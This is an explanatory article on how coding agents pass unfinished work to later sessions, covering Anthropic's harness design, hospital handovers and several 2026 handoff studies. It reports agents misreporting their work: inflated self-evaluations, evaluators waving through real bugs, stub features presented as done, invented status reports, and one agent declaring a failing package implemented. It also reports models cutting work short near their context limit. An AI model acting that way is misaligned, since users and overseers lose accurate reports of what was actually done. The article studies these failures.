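  "description": "The price list reports an error if the server is silent",
  "steps": [
    "Connect to a test server that never responds",
    "Open the price list",
    "Verify that an error message appears within 15 seconds"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Whoever writes this entry has to decide how long to wait and what the user should see, while "TODO: handle timeouts" leaves both open. Everything on this list also counts as unfinished until an agent has tested it, whereas a gap in ordinary code looks like finished work unless its author notes it. If an agent forgets to mention the timeout, it therefore stays marked as failing.

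Anthropic instructed the agent in later sessions to change only the `passes` field, and told it in strong terms that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. It chose JSON because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), who both work at Anthropic, point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* that the format doesn't prevent a bad edit.

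### Later sessions take one feature each

Every later session follows much the same routine:

1. It confirms which directory it is working in, then reads the progress file and the recent Git history.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that doesn't yet pass.
3. It starts the application with `init.sh` and checks that the basics still work. For the claude.ai clone, this meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If something is broken, the session repairs it before adding anything new.
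4. It builds the one feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
5. If the test succeeds, it sets `passes` to true.
6. It commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

The agent should end each session with the code in what Anthropic calls a "clean state", free of major bugs and orderly and documented enough that a developer could start on another feature without tidying up first. Working on one feature at a time also limits the damage if a session ends without warning. In the next session, the agent can use Git to go back to the last working version, losing at most one feature's worth of work.

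Each part of the design makes up for something that a person's "fix later" note takes for granted:

| What a "fix later" note counts on | What the design uses instead |
|---|---|
| The author is still around | Working code and a commit history, so that the next session has less to ask |
| The author remembers the context | The progress file, commit messages and `init.sh` |
| The author feels responsible | Instructions that give each session one failing feature and any repairs the basics need |
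| The author meets a cue | A routine that starts with the list, and a harness that starts new sessions while features still fail |

Of the things lasting memory provides, a progress file best replaces the cue to return to unfinished work. Parnin and Rugaber found that nothing prompts a programmer to look at a TODO comment again, but an agent with a progress file has to read its list in every session before it can choose its work.

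Memory is harder to replace. Suppose an agent building the price list discovers that the server is slow after midnight. The feature list has no entry for this, and the agent may change only the `passes` fields, so it has to record the discovery in the progress file, a commit message or a comment. Whether the agent in the next session learns of it then depends on how well the note is written, as with a TODO. A code comment would be in the right place, but Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to write no comments by default, and one short line at most. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* gives this instruction as an example of the strict rules that Anthropic has replaced with the model's own judgement.

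A fixed list can also preserve mistakes. According to Prabaker and Wilson, an agent could list hundreds of features in the first session and so commit later sessions to poor design decisions. An agent that finds a better design in a later session has no authority to change the list.

The list is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. If a session wrongly sets `passes` to true, later sessions have little reason to check that feature again. Anthropic reports that browser tools dramatically improved Claude's testing, but Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert windows through them, and features that used those windows tended to have more bugs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, written for a later model, recommends telling the model to check every claim of progress against a tool result from the same session. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented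 status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

Anthropic has not published success rates for the November design or comparisons of it with and without each part. It developed the design for web applications, whose features are unusually easy to turn into steps that an agent can check by clicking. It expects at least some of the lessons to apply to scientific research and financial modelling. Other researchers have since measured how much notes help an agent that takes over unfinished work.

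Independent developers arrived at similar methods. In July 2025, Geoffrey Huntley introduced the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt, originally in a fresh session each time. One such script, reproduced in *Harness engineering guide*, tells the agent to work on a single feature, commit it, and add to a progress file as a note "for the next person working in the codebase". The loop stops early only if the agent prints a phrase that means the whole plan is complete. An agent that prints this phrase too soon can therefore end the project before the work is done, whereas a wrong entry in Anthropic's feature list affects one feature.

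### Wrapping up near the limit

Some models start wrapping up unfinished work when they are near their context limit, or act as if they are. Anthropic calls this behaviour "context anxiety", a term that implies nothing about feelings. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that the behaviour was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction alone did not solve the problem. Compaction continues the same session, so the model could still wrap up early.

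Anthropic's harness therefore used context resets. It cleared the context window and started a new agent, far from its context limit, with a structured handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. This caused the memory loss that the shift-work comparison presents as the problem, but an agent with good notes and no memory of the earlier work did better than one that remembered more and hurried. The resets added complexity, cost and delay, and the new agent depended entirely on the handoff.

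Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when Anthropic tried the same harness with Opus 4.5, the early wrapping-up was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". The March article is slightly more cautious and says Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" the early wrapping-up. The new version of the harness ran each build as one continuous session and relied on compaction.

A new model removed the need for the resets in all of these accounts, but the accounts differ on which one. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson described context anxiety as a problem of Opus 4.5 that disappeared with Opus 4.6, one model later than in Anthropic's written accounts. None of these sources includes a measurement, such as how often each model stopped early at a given distance from the limit.

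A more capable model, Claude Fable 5, still shows traces of the behaviour. Anthropic reports that in very long sessions it occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand off its work, or cuts the work short. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining context. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or, if they can't, to tell the model that it has ample context left. This fits the context explanation for deferral, since showing the countdown can change how much work the same model leaves undone.

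Developers have to warn the agent about losing its context without encouraging it to stop. Anthropic's memory tool, which lets a model keep files between sessions, automatically adds an instruction headed "ASSUME INTERRUPTION". It warns the model that its context window might be reset at any moment and that it risks losing any progress it hasn't recorded, according to Anthropic's *Memory tool*. For harnesses that compact or save context, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests a longer instruction to save progress near the limit and then carry on working. The two are compatible, but an agent given only the warning might take it as a reason to finish quickly.

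The same guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, also suggests that developers consider resetting to a fresh context window instead of using compaction, because recent models are very good at working out a project's state from its files. Its sample test list has three states, "passing", "failing" and "not started", so a new session can see whether work on a test has already begun. Its sample progress note names the next test to investigate.

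### A separate agent to judge the work

The harness that Anthropic described in March 2026 divides the work among three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner leaves out most technical detail because a mistake there would carry over into everything built from it. A generator writes the program in stages called sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator then uses the running program in a browser, looks for bugs, and fails the sprint if the result is below a set standard.

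The evaluator is there because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The two agents negotiate each sprint in advance by exchanging files. The generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator objects until they agree. In one sprint, the agreement had 27 criteria for a single part of the program. The generator can't later decide, without the evaluator's consent, that an awkward part was never included.

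Anthropic asked this harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program that lets users make simple video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the keyboard. The three agents produced a game that a person could play, though it had faults, including a wall too high to jump over. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the three-agent run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's run. Much of the difference in quality could come from the extra time and money, so this one comparison doesn't show how much the division of roles contributed.

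The evaluator also deferred work. In early runs, it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the program. Prabaker and Wilson describe early evaluators that put off bugs when they should have required a fix. An Anthropic engineer spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs and correcting its instructions before its judgements seemed reasonable. Even so, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of its own work.

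With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the program after the build. The new harness made a music production program in about four hours, for $124. In its first review, the evaluator found that several central features were display-only. Users could see audio clips on the timeline, for instance, but couldn't move them. In its second review, it reported that audio recording was "still stub-only (button toggles but no mic capture)".

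A user would think the recording button worked until they tried to play something back. Anthropic concluded that the generator still tended to leave stubs when nobody checked its work, though the evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on easier tasks.

Anthropic concluded that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. It therefore removed the resets and the sprints, but the agents still shared their work through files. Prabaker and Wilson recommend two kinds of record for whoever continues a project. One is a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs the evaluator found, and whether the fixes worked. The other is an up-to-date description of the repository. A successor can use the log to avoid repeating a failed repair, since finished code rarely shows which repairs failed.

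Any progress file leaves something out, and so does compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. For developers whose own software compacts the history, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* provides an instruction to preserve, among other things, "anything still open, unresolved, promised, or expected to happen next". The instruction covers deferred work, but details can still be lost when agents summarize one another's summaries.

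Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, Managed Agents, also keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window. Anthropic explains that the model can reread the events before a particular step, so the harness doesn't have to predict which details will matter. If the agent learned about the slow server in the first session and the harness gives the next session access to that log, the agent can still find the fact there, but only if it suspects that there is something to look for.

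### The hospital shift handover

Hospitals have long had to pass unfinished work from one person to another. A doctor going off duty hands over patients who need treatment overnight to a colleague who may never have met them. Unlike a TODO comment, a handover is designed for a different person to continue the work.

The best-known attempt to improve handovers between doctors is I-PASS, named after the five parts of a handover. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is (illness severity), summarizes the case (patient summary), lists the remaining tasks (action list), and explains what might go wrong and how to respond (situation awareness and contingency plans). The incoming doctor then repeats the main points and asks questions (synthesis by receiver).

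Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. They compared error rates across 10,740 admissions before and after nine hospitals introduced it for doctors training in pediatrics. The hospitals also trained the doctors in communication, had senior doctors observe handovers, and ran a campaign to keep the new practice going. The researchers actively looked for errors instead of relying on voluntary reports.

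| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Harm that doctors could not have prevented showed no statistically significant change, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient. But the study had no comparison group that kept the old methods over the same period, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The study also can't separate the effect of the five-part format from that of the training and observation.

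Anthropic's progress file resembles the patient summary, and its feature list resembles the action list. The November design has no set place for contingency plans, such as "if the price server is slow after midnight, wait longer and don't retry", though an agent could write them in the progress file.

The comparison fails most clearly at the last step of I-PASS, where the doctor taking over repeats the summary to the person who gave it. That person can correct misunderstandings and can usually answer questions by telephone later. When a new agent session reads the progress file, the session that wrote it has ended, so nobody is there to correct a misreading. The new session can test the program instead, which may show that a feature is broken but not why its author chose an odd design.

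Doctors also know when their shift ends and can set aside time to prepare. An agent may run out of context in the middle of a feature, so Anthropic has it keep records throughout the work. An unfinished function may also sit unnoticed until someone uses it, whereas a patient who gets worse can call for help or set off an alarm.

The agent's successor has some advantages over the doctor. It can rerun every test and restore an earlier version of the program if a change goes wrong. But it is often the same model as its predecessor, so it may make the same wrong guess, whereas a second doctor may notice what the first one missed.

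## Two experiments in which one agent continues another's work

Two studies from June 2026 measured different aspects of one agent taking over another's work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted agents partway through repairs and gave their successors the same files with different notes. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gave agents the same task on code that either a person or an agent had written.

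### The same files with different notes

"Handoff debt" is KC and Budathoki's name for the extra work a successor has to do because its predecessor left things unexplained. They measured it on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects in which hidden tests decide whether a repair works. The tasks were ones rated as taking a person between 15 minutes and four hours. A small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, began each task, and the experimenters took a copy of its files at up to three fixed points:

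- after it first changed the program's code (75 handoffs)
- after it first saw the result of a test or similar check on the changed code (75 handoffs)
- after it first changed the code again following a failed check (31 handoffs, since many runs never got that far)

This made 181 handoffs. For each one, a successor started from the copied files and the original bug report, in four separate runs:

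- With the files only, it had no record of what the predecessor had done.
- With the raw log, it also saw the predecessor's commands, edits and test results up to the interruption.
- With a summary, it saw a free-form account that the predecessor's model had written from the log.
- With structured notes, it saw a form with fixed fields. A program filled in facts such as the changed files and the last test command. The predecessor's model filled in the rest, including what it had done, what remained uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next.

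For the price server, part of a structured note might look like this:

```text
Changed source files: prices.py
Latest validation evidence: test with a silent server fails, uncaught error
Work completed: added a 10-second timeout to the request
Remaining uncertainty: whether 10 seconds is enough after midnight
Recommended next action: decide what callers get when no answer comes
```

A note like "TODO: handle timeouts" can omit all of this. The form at least has fields for it, though the model may still fill them in badly.

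In all four conditions, the successor learned from its instructions that another agent had already worked on the task and that the work might be complete, partial or wrong. It was also instructed to check any notes against the files. So even a successor that received only the files knew it was taking over another agent's work.

The successors were Qwen again, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Devstral Small 2, for a total of 2,172 runs. KC and Budathoki counted each successor's steps, counting each model action and each tool response separately. They also counted prompt tokens, the pieces of text that the model read, including text it read again at each step. Every kind of record reduced both measures compared with the files alone. The median number of steps fell by 20% to 59%, and prompt tokens by 42% to 63%.

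### One pair of models in numbers

When Qwen took over from Qwen, the four conditions compared as follows:

| What the successor received | Median steps | Median prompt tokens | Handoffs solved, of 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1,630,000 | 84 (46.4%) |
| Raw log | 41 | 811,000 | 95 (52.5%) |
| Summary | 53 | 602,000 | 93 (51.4%) |
| Structured notes | 55 | 660,000 | 92 (50.8%) |

The successor given only the files started with the shortest prompt but read the most text overall. Across all the successors, the first prompt was typically about 7,200 characters long with only the files, 9,800 with the summary and 87,000 with the raw log. A model rereads its growing history at every step, so 58 extra steps added more reading than the long log did. The summary saved the most reading because it kept the first prompt short, although the raw log saved more steps.

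These totals don't include writing the notes, which probably added little compared with what the notes saved, since the writer's output was limited to 1,600 tokens.

The effect of notes on whether Qwen solved the task was less certain. With the raw log, Qwen solved 17 handoffs that it had failed with only the files, and failed 6 that it had solved with only the files. If the log made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The split was 16 to 7 for the summary and 15 to 7 for the structured notes. Splits at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% and 13% of the time, so these two results are weak evidence that notes help an agent solve more tasks.

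The benefit depends heavily on the successor model. Of the other two successors, notes raised Gemma's success rate by less than two percentage points and Devstral's by about ten, from a low starting point of 34.3%. The raw log raised Devstral's rate by almost 15 points.

Even Devstral's gain came mostly from not breaking working fixes. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the predecessor had already fixed the bug when the experimenters interrupted it, so the successor only had to keep the fix working. With the files alone, Devstral did so in 47 cases and broke the fix in the other 14. With a summary, it broke only one. This difference of 13 cases accounts for most of the 17 additional handoffs that Devstral solved with a summary.

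Notes made less difference when work remained. Of the 110 handoffs that needed completing, Devstral finished 15 with the files alone and 18 with a summary. Qwen finished 26 and 31, respectively, and Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without. These small models failed to finish most of the repairs, whatever the predecessor wrote down.

The savings in effort held up better. KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times in each condition, and the median number of steps again fell by 43% to 59%. They also had Gemma and Devstral begin the tasks. In all nine pairings of predecessor and successor, the raw log reduced the median number of steps. But every handoff in the study was a single transfer, so mistakes in the notes could not build up along a chain of agents.

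### After a failed test

Successors given only the files needed the most steps when the predecessor had already responded to a failed check. Qwen needed a median of 122 steps at that point, compared with 101 after a first edit and 93 after a first check. Gemma and Devstral also needed the most steps at that point, with medians of 63 and 191.

KC and Budathoki attribute this to the files containing only the latest version of the code. By that point, the predecessor has learned which check failed and has changed the code because of it, but the files don't record the failure or the earlier code. Suppose an agent makes `fetch_prices` retry after a timeout, sees that this slows the server further, and removes the retry. The file now has no trace of the attempt, and a successor may well repeat it.

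Another reason may be that bugs whose first repair fails are harder, so any successor would need more steps. The study can't fully separate the two explanations. The raw log did help here. Qwen solved 15 of the 31 handoffs with it and 11 without, and Devstral solved 12 instead of 6. But Gemma solved 10 with a summary and 12 with the files alone, and with only 31 handoffs, a few cases change the percentages a lot.

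A note may also omit a detail the next agent needs. In a task from the testing tool pytest, Qwen failed with the structured note, which left it unclear whether the predecessor's tests had passed, but succeeded with the summary and with the raw log. In a task from the documentation generator Sphinx, Qwen succeeded only with the structured note, which named the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial repair. These are single runs, so some of the results may be due to chance.

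### When a stronger or weaker model wrote the log

The models in *Handoff Debt* were all small and roughly similar in size. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one from the same company. They used Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and switched models at seven points. The successor always kept the predecessor's edited files, and it also received the full log, a summary, or only a message that a previous agent had worked on the task.

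The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switching points:

| Handoff | Full log | Predecessor's summary | No log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% |

The stronger model did better without the weaker model's log, but the weaker model did worse without the stronger model's log. Haiku also needed 1.6 times as many steps without Opus's log as with a summary of it, and Luna needed twice as many without Sol's log. The extra steps are consistent with the finding in *Handoff Debt* that a successor without a record has to rediscover what its predecessor knew.

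The results for stronger successors qualify that finding. A log contains mistakes as well as discoveries, and a capable model may do better to form its own view. The way each team presented the log may also have affected the results. KC and Budathoki labelled it as another agent's history and asked the successor to check it. Ganz and colleagues presented the full log as the successor's own history, without telling it that the model had changed. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models.

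When Opus took over from Haiku, the cheapest way to get a good result would have been to discard Haiku's work and start over. Continuing with the full log cost $1.61 per task on average. Starting over would have cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and would have solved 79.2% of the tasks. Naur similarly advised teams that inherit a program without its theory to discard it and solve the problem afresh.

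The weaker model's files also seem to have hindered its successor, and better notes can't fix code that leads a successor in the wrong direction. Even without the log, Opus solved fewer tasks starting from Haiku's files than from a clean start (72.4% against 79.2%), and Sol solved fewer starting from Luna's (79.7% against 83.7%).

### The same task on human or agent code

Patel and colleagues studied the effect of the code itself with a method they call CodeThread. It turns a task from an existing benchmark into two tasks, one after the other:

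1. The experimenters take a working program and remove the bodies of certain functions, leaving stubs.
2. A language model describes what each missing function should do, and an agent writes the functions again from this description. The original program serves as the human version.
3. An agent then does the benchmark's original task, such as fixing a bug, once on the human version and once on the agent's version. The same hidden tests score both results.

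To enter the comparison, the agent's version had to pass all the tests of the program's existing behaviour and fail all the tests for the second task. Passing any of the second set would have meant that the agent had already done some of the work. Both versions therefore had the same test results at the start of the second task, so the experiment mainly compares two authors' ways of writing the same functions. *Handoff Debt* instead keeps the code fixed and varies what the successor knows about it.

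The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when it built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only tasks where all four models had produced a usable first version. The number of tasks is published for FeatBench, and the other numbers can be worked out from the percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude | GPT-5 | GLM | MiniMax |
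|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was on SWE-Bench Pro, where GLM solved 117 tasks on human code and 83 on its own.

The clearest exception is Claude's gain on FeatBench, but that benchmark has only 16 tasks, and Claude solved nine instead of eight. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on the same benchmark amounts to two tasks, and every figure in the Multilingual row amounts to one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the two larger benchmarks. GPT-5 showed almost no effect on either, which is a more serious exception than Claude's extra task. Patel and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's score had less room to fall on SWE-Bench Pro,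 because it solved fewer tasks there on human code than the other models did.

In 454 of the roughly 2,500 pairs of attempts, one attempt succeeded and the other failed. The attempt on human code was the successful one in 64.3% of these cases, and the attempt on agent code in 35.7%. Across all pairs, the success rate was about five percentage points higher on human code. Each attempt ran only once, so many of the 454 differences may be due to luck, but luck alone would favour the two sides about equally.

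### Input checks and error handling

To find out why agent code did worse, Patel and colleagues looked for features that predicted which of the two attempts succeeded when only one did. They tested the functions written in the first step with four standard measures of how hard code is to maintain, including cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths a program can take through a function. None of the four predicted which attempt succeeded.

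When only one attempt succeeded, it was more likely to be the one on human code if the agent had changed input checks or error handling. A language model identified these changes by comparing the human and agent versions of each function. It looked for checks the agent had added or removed, default values silently substituted for missing data, and errors handled differently. The odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the model found such a change. For example, if 60 out of 100 single successes were on human code without such a change, about 73 out of 100 would be with one. Repeating the analysis with a different model gave a similar figure, 1.70.

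In one case, a C function written by a person reported failure to its caller. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the error and carried on. This later made a test of the second task fail.

The same could happen with `fetch_prices`. A human version might let the timeout error through, while an agent's version catches it and returns an empty list. Both versions pass the tests if the test server always responds. An agent later asked to show a message when prices are unavailable might expect an error. Its code for showing the message would then never run, and users would see an empty chart. The first agent left no TODO about this because it considered the job done.

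Human code was also more likely to win when the agent's second change added more lines on top of agent code than on top of human code. But the extra lines may be a symptom of the agent struggling.

These predictors explain only a small part of the difference. A language model examined 262 cases in which the attempt on agent code failed, the attempt on human code succeeded, and the agent's functions differed in more than style. It attributed the failure to those functional differences in 54 cases (20.6%) and judged the failure unrelated to them in 195.

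The hidden tests also favour the human version in one respect, because they come from the project that the human code belongs to. In one of the study's examples, the human function rejects a call with two lists, and the agent's function accepts it. The agent doing the second task changed a different function, but the attempt failed because a test checked for the rejection. That difference in behaviour doesn't show that the first agent's code was harder to extend.

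Patel and colleagues did not test people who take over agent code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which developers extended programs without AI help. Other developers had written some of those programs with AI assistants, and the trial found no clear evidence that these were quicker to extend. Since people had worked on that code too, the result may not hold for code that an agent wrote alone.

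### TODO comments in the inherited code

Neither experiment tests TODO comments directly. In *Handoff Debt*, any comments in the predecessor's code were present in all four conditions, so their effect can't be isolated. In CodeThread, the judge treated differences in comments as cosmetic. Its label for unfinished functions covered a `return` statement with a TODO beside it, but most such functions would have failed the tests and been excluded before the comparison.

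*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares agents' work on cleaner and messier versions of the same programs. For two of the programs, the researchers removed TODO and FIXME markers from both versions, along with markers that tell checking tools to ignore a line. This didn't change the difference in the agents' effort between the two versions, which suggests that such markers generally have little effect on how much work an agent does. The result doesn't show whether an agent assigned to fix `fetch_prices` would benefit from finding "TODO: handle timeouts" in it.

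KC and Budathoki's method could answer that question with a small change. The successors would all get the same unfinished function, but it would contain no comment for some, the three-word TODO for others, and two sentences about the server for the rest.

### Failed work that looks finished

*SWE-Residual*, a benchmark published in October by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), collects work in which the previous agent, unlike one that leaves a TODO comment, had not acknowledged that anything was missing. The researchers had three models attempt tasks from two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE (long programming tasks) and Terminal-Bench (work across a whole computer). They kept attempts that the agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. After review, they had 198 attempts from 111 tasks.

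Five other agents then received the original request and the files or machine as the first agent had left them. Nobody told them about the earlier, failed attempt. The table compares their success on DeepSWE tasks with their success on the same tasks from a clean start.

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success from a failed attempt | Failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
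|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, success fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points. These drops are much larger than those in CodeThread, where the inherited code worked.

The median inherited attempt on DeepSWE passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The remaining faults were also within the agents' abilities, since each agent, working from a clean start, passed between 73% and 88% of the tests that the inherited attempts failed.

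Li and colleagues call the problem "acceptance bias", meaning that agents treated the earlier work as the definition of the job instead of comparing it with the request. All of the agents looked at the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started again. An agent may have good reason to keep changes that could be the user's own, but that doesn't explain why the agents also rarely edited files that needed changes the first agent had not made. They changed at least one of these files in 40% to 48% of runs from a clean start, but in only 7% to 15% after inheriting an attempt.

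In one run, Gemini inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which Gemini could pass from a clean start. It inspected the changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. It wrote in its final message, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." Anthropic had described this kind of premature declaration of success a year earlier.

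Li and colleagues sampled 30 failed runs from GPT-6 Sol. In 11 of them, the agent failed even though it had correctly identified the fault and tried to repair it.

The experiment had no condition with a warning or a handoff note, so it can't show how much of the loss an honest note would have prevented. The same method works on any benchmark with hidden tests, and researchers could use the resulting attempts for training as well as evaluation.

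### Agents that extend their own code

An agent that inherits its own code may not succeed either. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems that grow in stages, 196 in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add other languages, more complex patterns and automatic corrections. The agent starts each stage with the code from the previous one but no record of the earlier conversation. If it first assumed that every file would be in Python, it has to deal with that decision later without remembering why it made it.

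None of the 15 models in the study completed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. Newer models have barely improved on this. On the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra scores 16.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 13.3%. The measure is strict, because one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only the tests for each new stage were counted.

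Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 2 and 9 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 144 lines. The small functions weigh 2 × 3 = 6 each, or 60 together, and the large one weighs 20 × 12 = 240, so erosion is 240/300, or 80%.

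Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of the agents' attempts. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. Erosion also rose in the version histories of 53% of 473 Python projects on GitHub, but by smaller amounts. The comparison is rough because each stage adds a whole feature, while a change in a project's history can be small.

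These results don't show that the agents failed because their code had eroded. Later stages may have been harder, and no agent did the same stages on well-organised code written by someone else. CodeThread made a similar comparison and found that complexity predicted failure poorly. But it covered only two steps, which may be too few for complexity to become a problem.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two sets of instructions on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other told the agent to plan before writing. With either set, the agents wrote better-organised code from the start but passed slightly fewer stages on average, and their code usually still got worse as the work went on. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits ended with better code than it started with.

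## Eight agents in a row and a 300-character note

In *Handoff Debt*, each successor took over only once and had a bug report describing what the finished work should do. Some agents have to learn over many sessions how an unfamiliar system behaves, and pass on what they know so far. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much of that knowledge survives in a chain of eight agents when each leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters, about 50 words.

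### A world with hidden rules

Liu used 56 small text programs, called worlds, whose rules the agent has to discover. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. These are its rules:

- Two of the lamps show, as off, dim, bright or blinking, how to set the two dials.
- One button starts a timed operation and earns the first of five marks.
- The other button completes the operation, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one further move first.
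- If three moves pass after the first button without a correct completion, everything stops.
- Four completions earn the remaining marks and win the game.

The screen has no explanation of any of this, and nobody tells the agent the goal. The agent reads the screen, replies with one to five short actions and sees what changes. An attempt, called a life, ends when the agent wins, runs out of moves or sets off a rule that stops everything. Each life's score is the number of marks reached, from 0 to 5.

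Someone who knew the rules could state them in fewer than 200 characters:

```text
Two lamps show how to set the two dials. Set them, press the first button, make one other move, then press the second. Finish within three moves or everything stops. Do this four times.
```

Each world comes in 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and the version changes from one life to the next. A winning sequence of moves copied from one version wins in another at most 5% of the time, so a note helps only if it contains something true of every version. The names on the screen are invented words, so a model can't recognise anything from its training.

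Each world's designer also wrote a note stating all the rules within 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest model in the study, won 95.8% of lives with this note and 0.6% without it. Agents therefore fail because they lack knowledge that would have fitted in the note. Such a note is still hard to write. Several of the designers' notes contained every rule, but the model could not win with them until their wording was improved.

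### Six conditions

Liu compared six conditions. Two are single lives: Solo shows how an agent does when it knows nothing, and Oracle shows how it does with the designer's note. The other four are sequences of eight lives.

| Condition | What the agent has when it plays | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo (S) | Nothing | No note |
| Relay (R) | The previous agent's note | The previous note and the life just played |
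| Compaction relay (C) | The previous agent's note | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
| Record relay (F) | The record of every earlier life | No note |
| Memory (M) | Its own full history, as one agent playing all eight lives | No note |
| Oracle (O) | The designer's note | No note |

A record contains the screens and actions of a life, but not the agent's reasoning. The four sequences used the same versions of each world in the same order. Their scores are averages over lives five to eight, after the agents had time to learn.

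The handoff loss is the Memory score minus the Relay score. It has three possible sources, because a chain with notes changes the agent, shortens the past to 300 characters, and makes each writer work from an earlier note. The two conditions in between separate them:

- Memory minus Record relay is the cost of changing the agent, since both have the full record.
- Record relay minus Compaction relay is the cost of one compression, since the agent now gets 300 characters written from the full record.
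- Compaction relay minus Relay is the cost of repeated compression, since the writer now has only the last note and one life.

For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where it lost the most, the scores were 4.24 for Memory, 4.29 for Record relay, 3.47 for Compaction relay and 1.65 for Relay. The loss therefore splits as follows:

```text
M − R       = (M − F)       + (F − C)       + (C − R)
4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)
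2.59        = −0.05         + 0.82          + 1.82
```

Changing the agent cost nothing, fitting the past into 300 characters once cost 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the last one cost another 1.82, or 70% of the total. Liu ran the same comparison for two other OpenAI models, each on its own ten worst worlds:

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Handoff loss |
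|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
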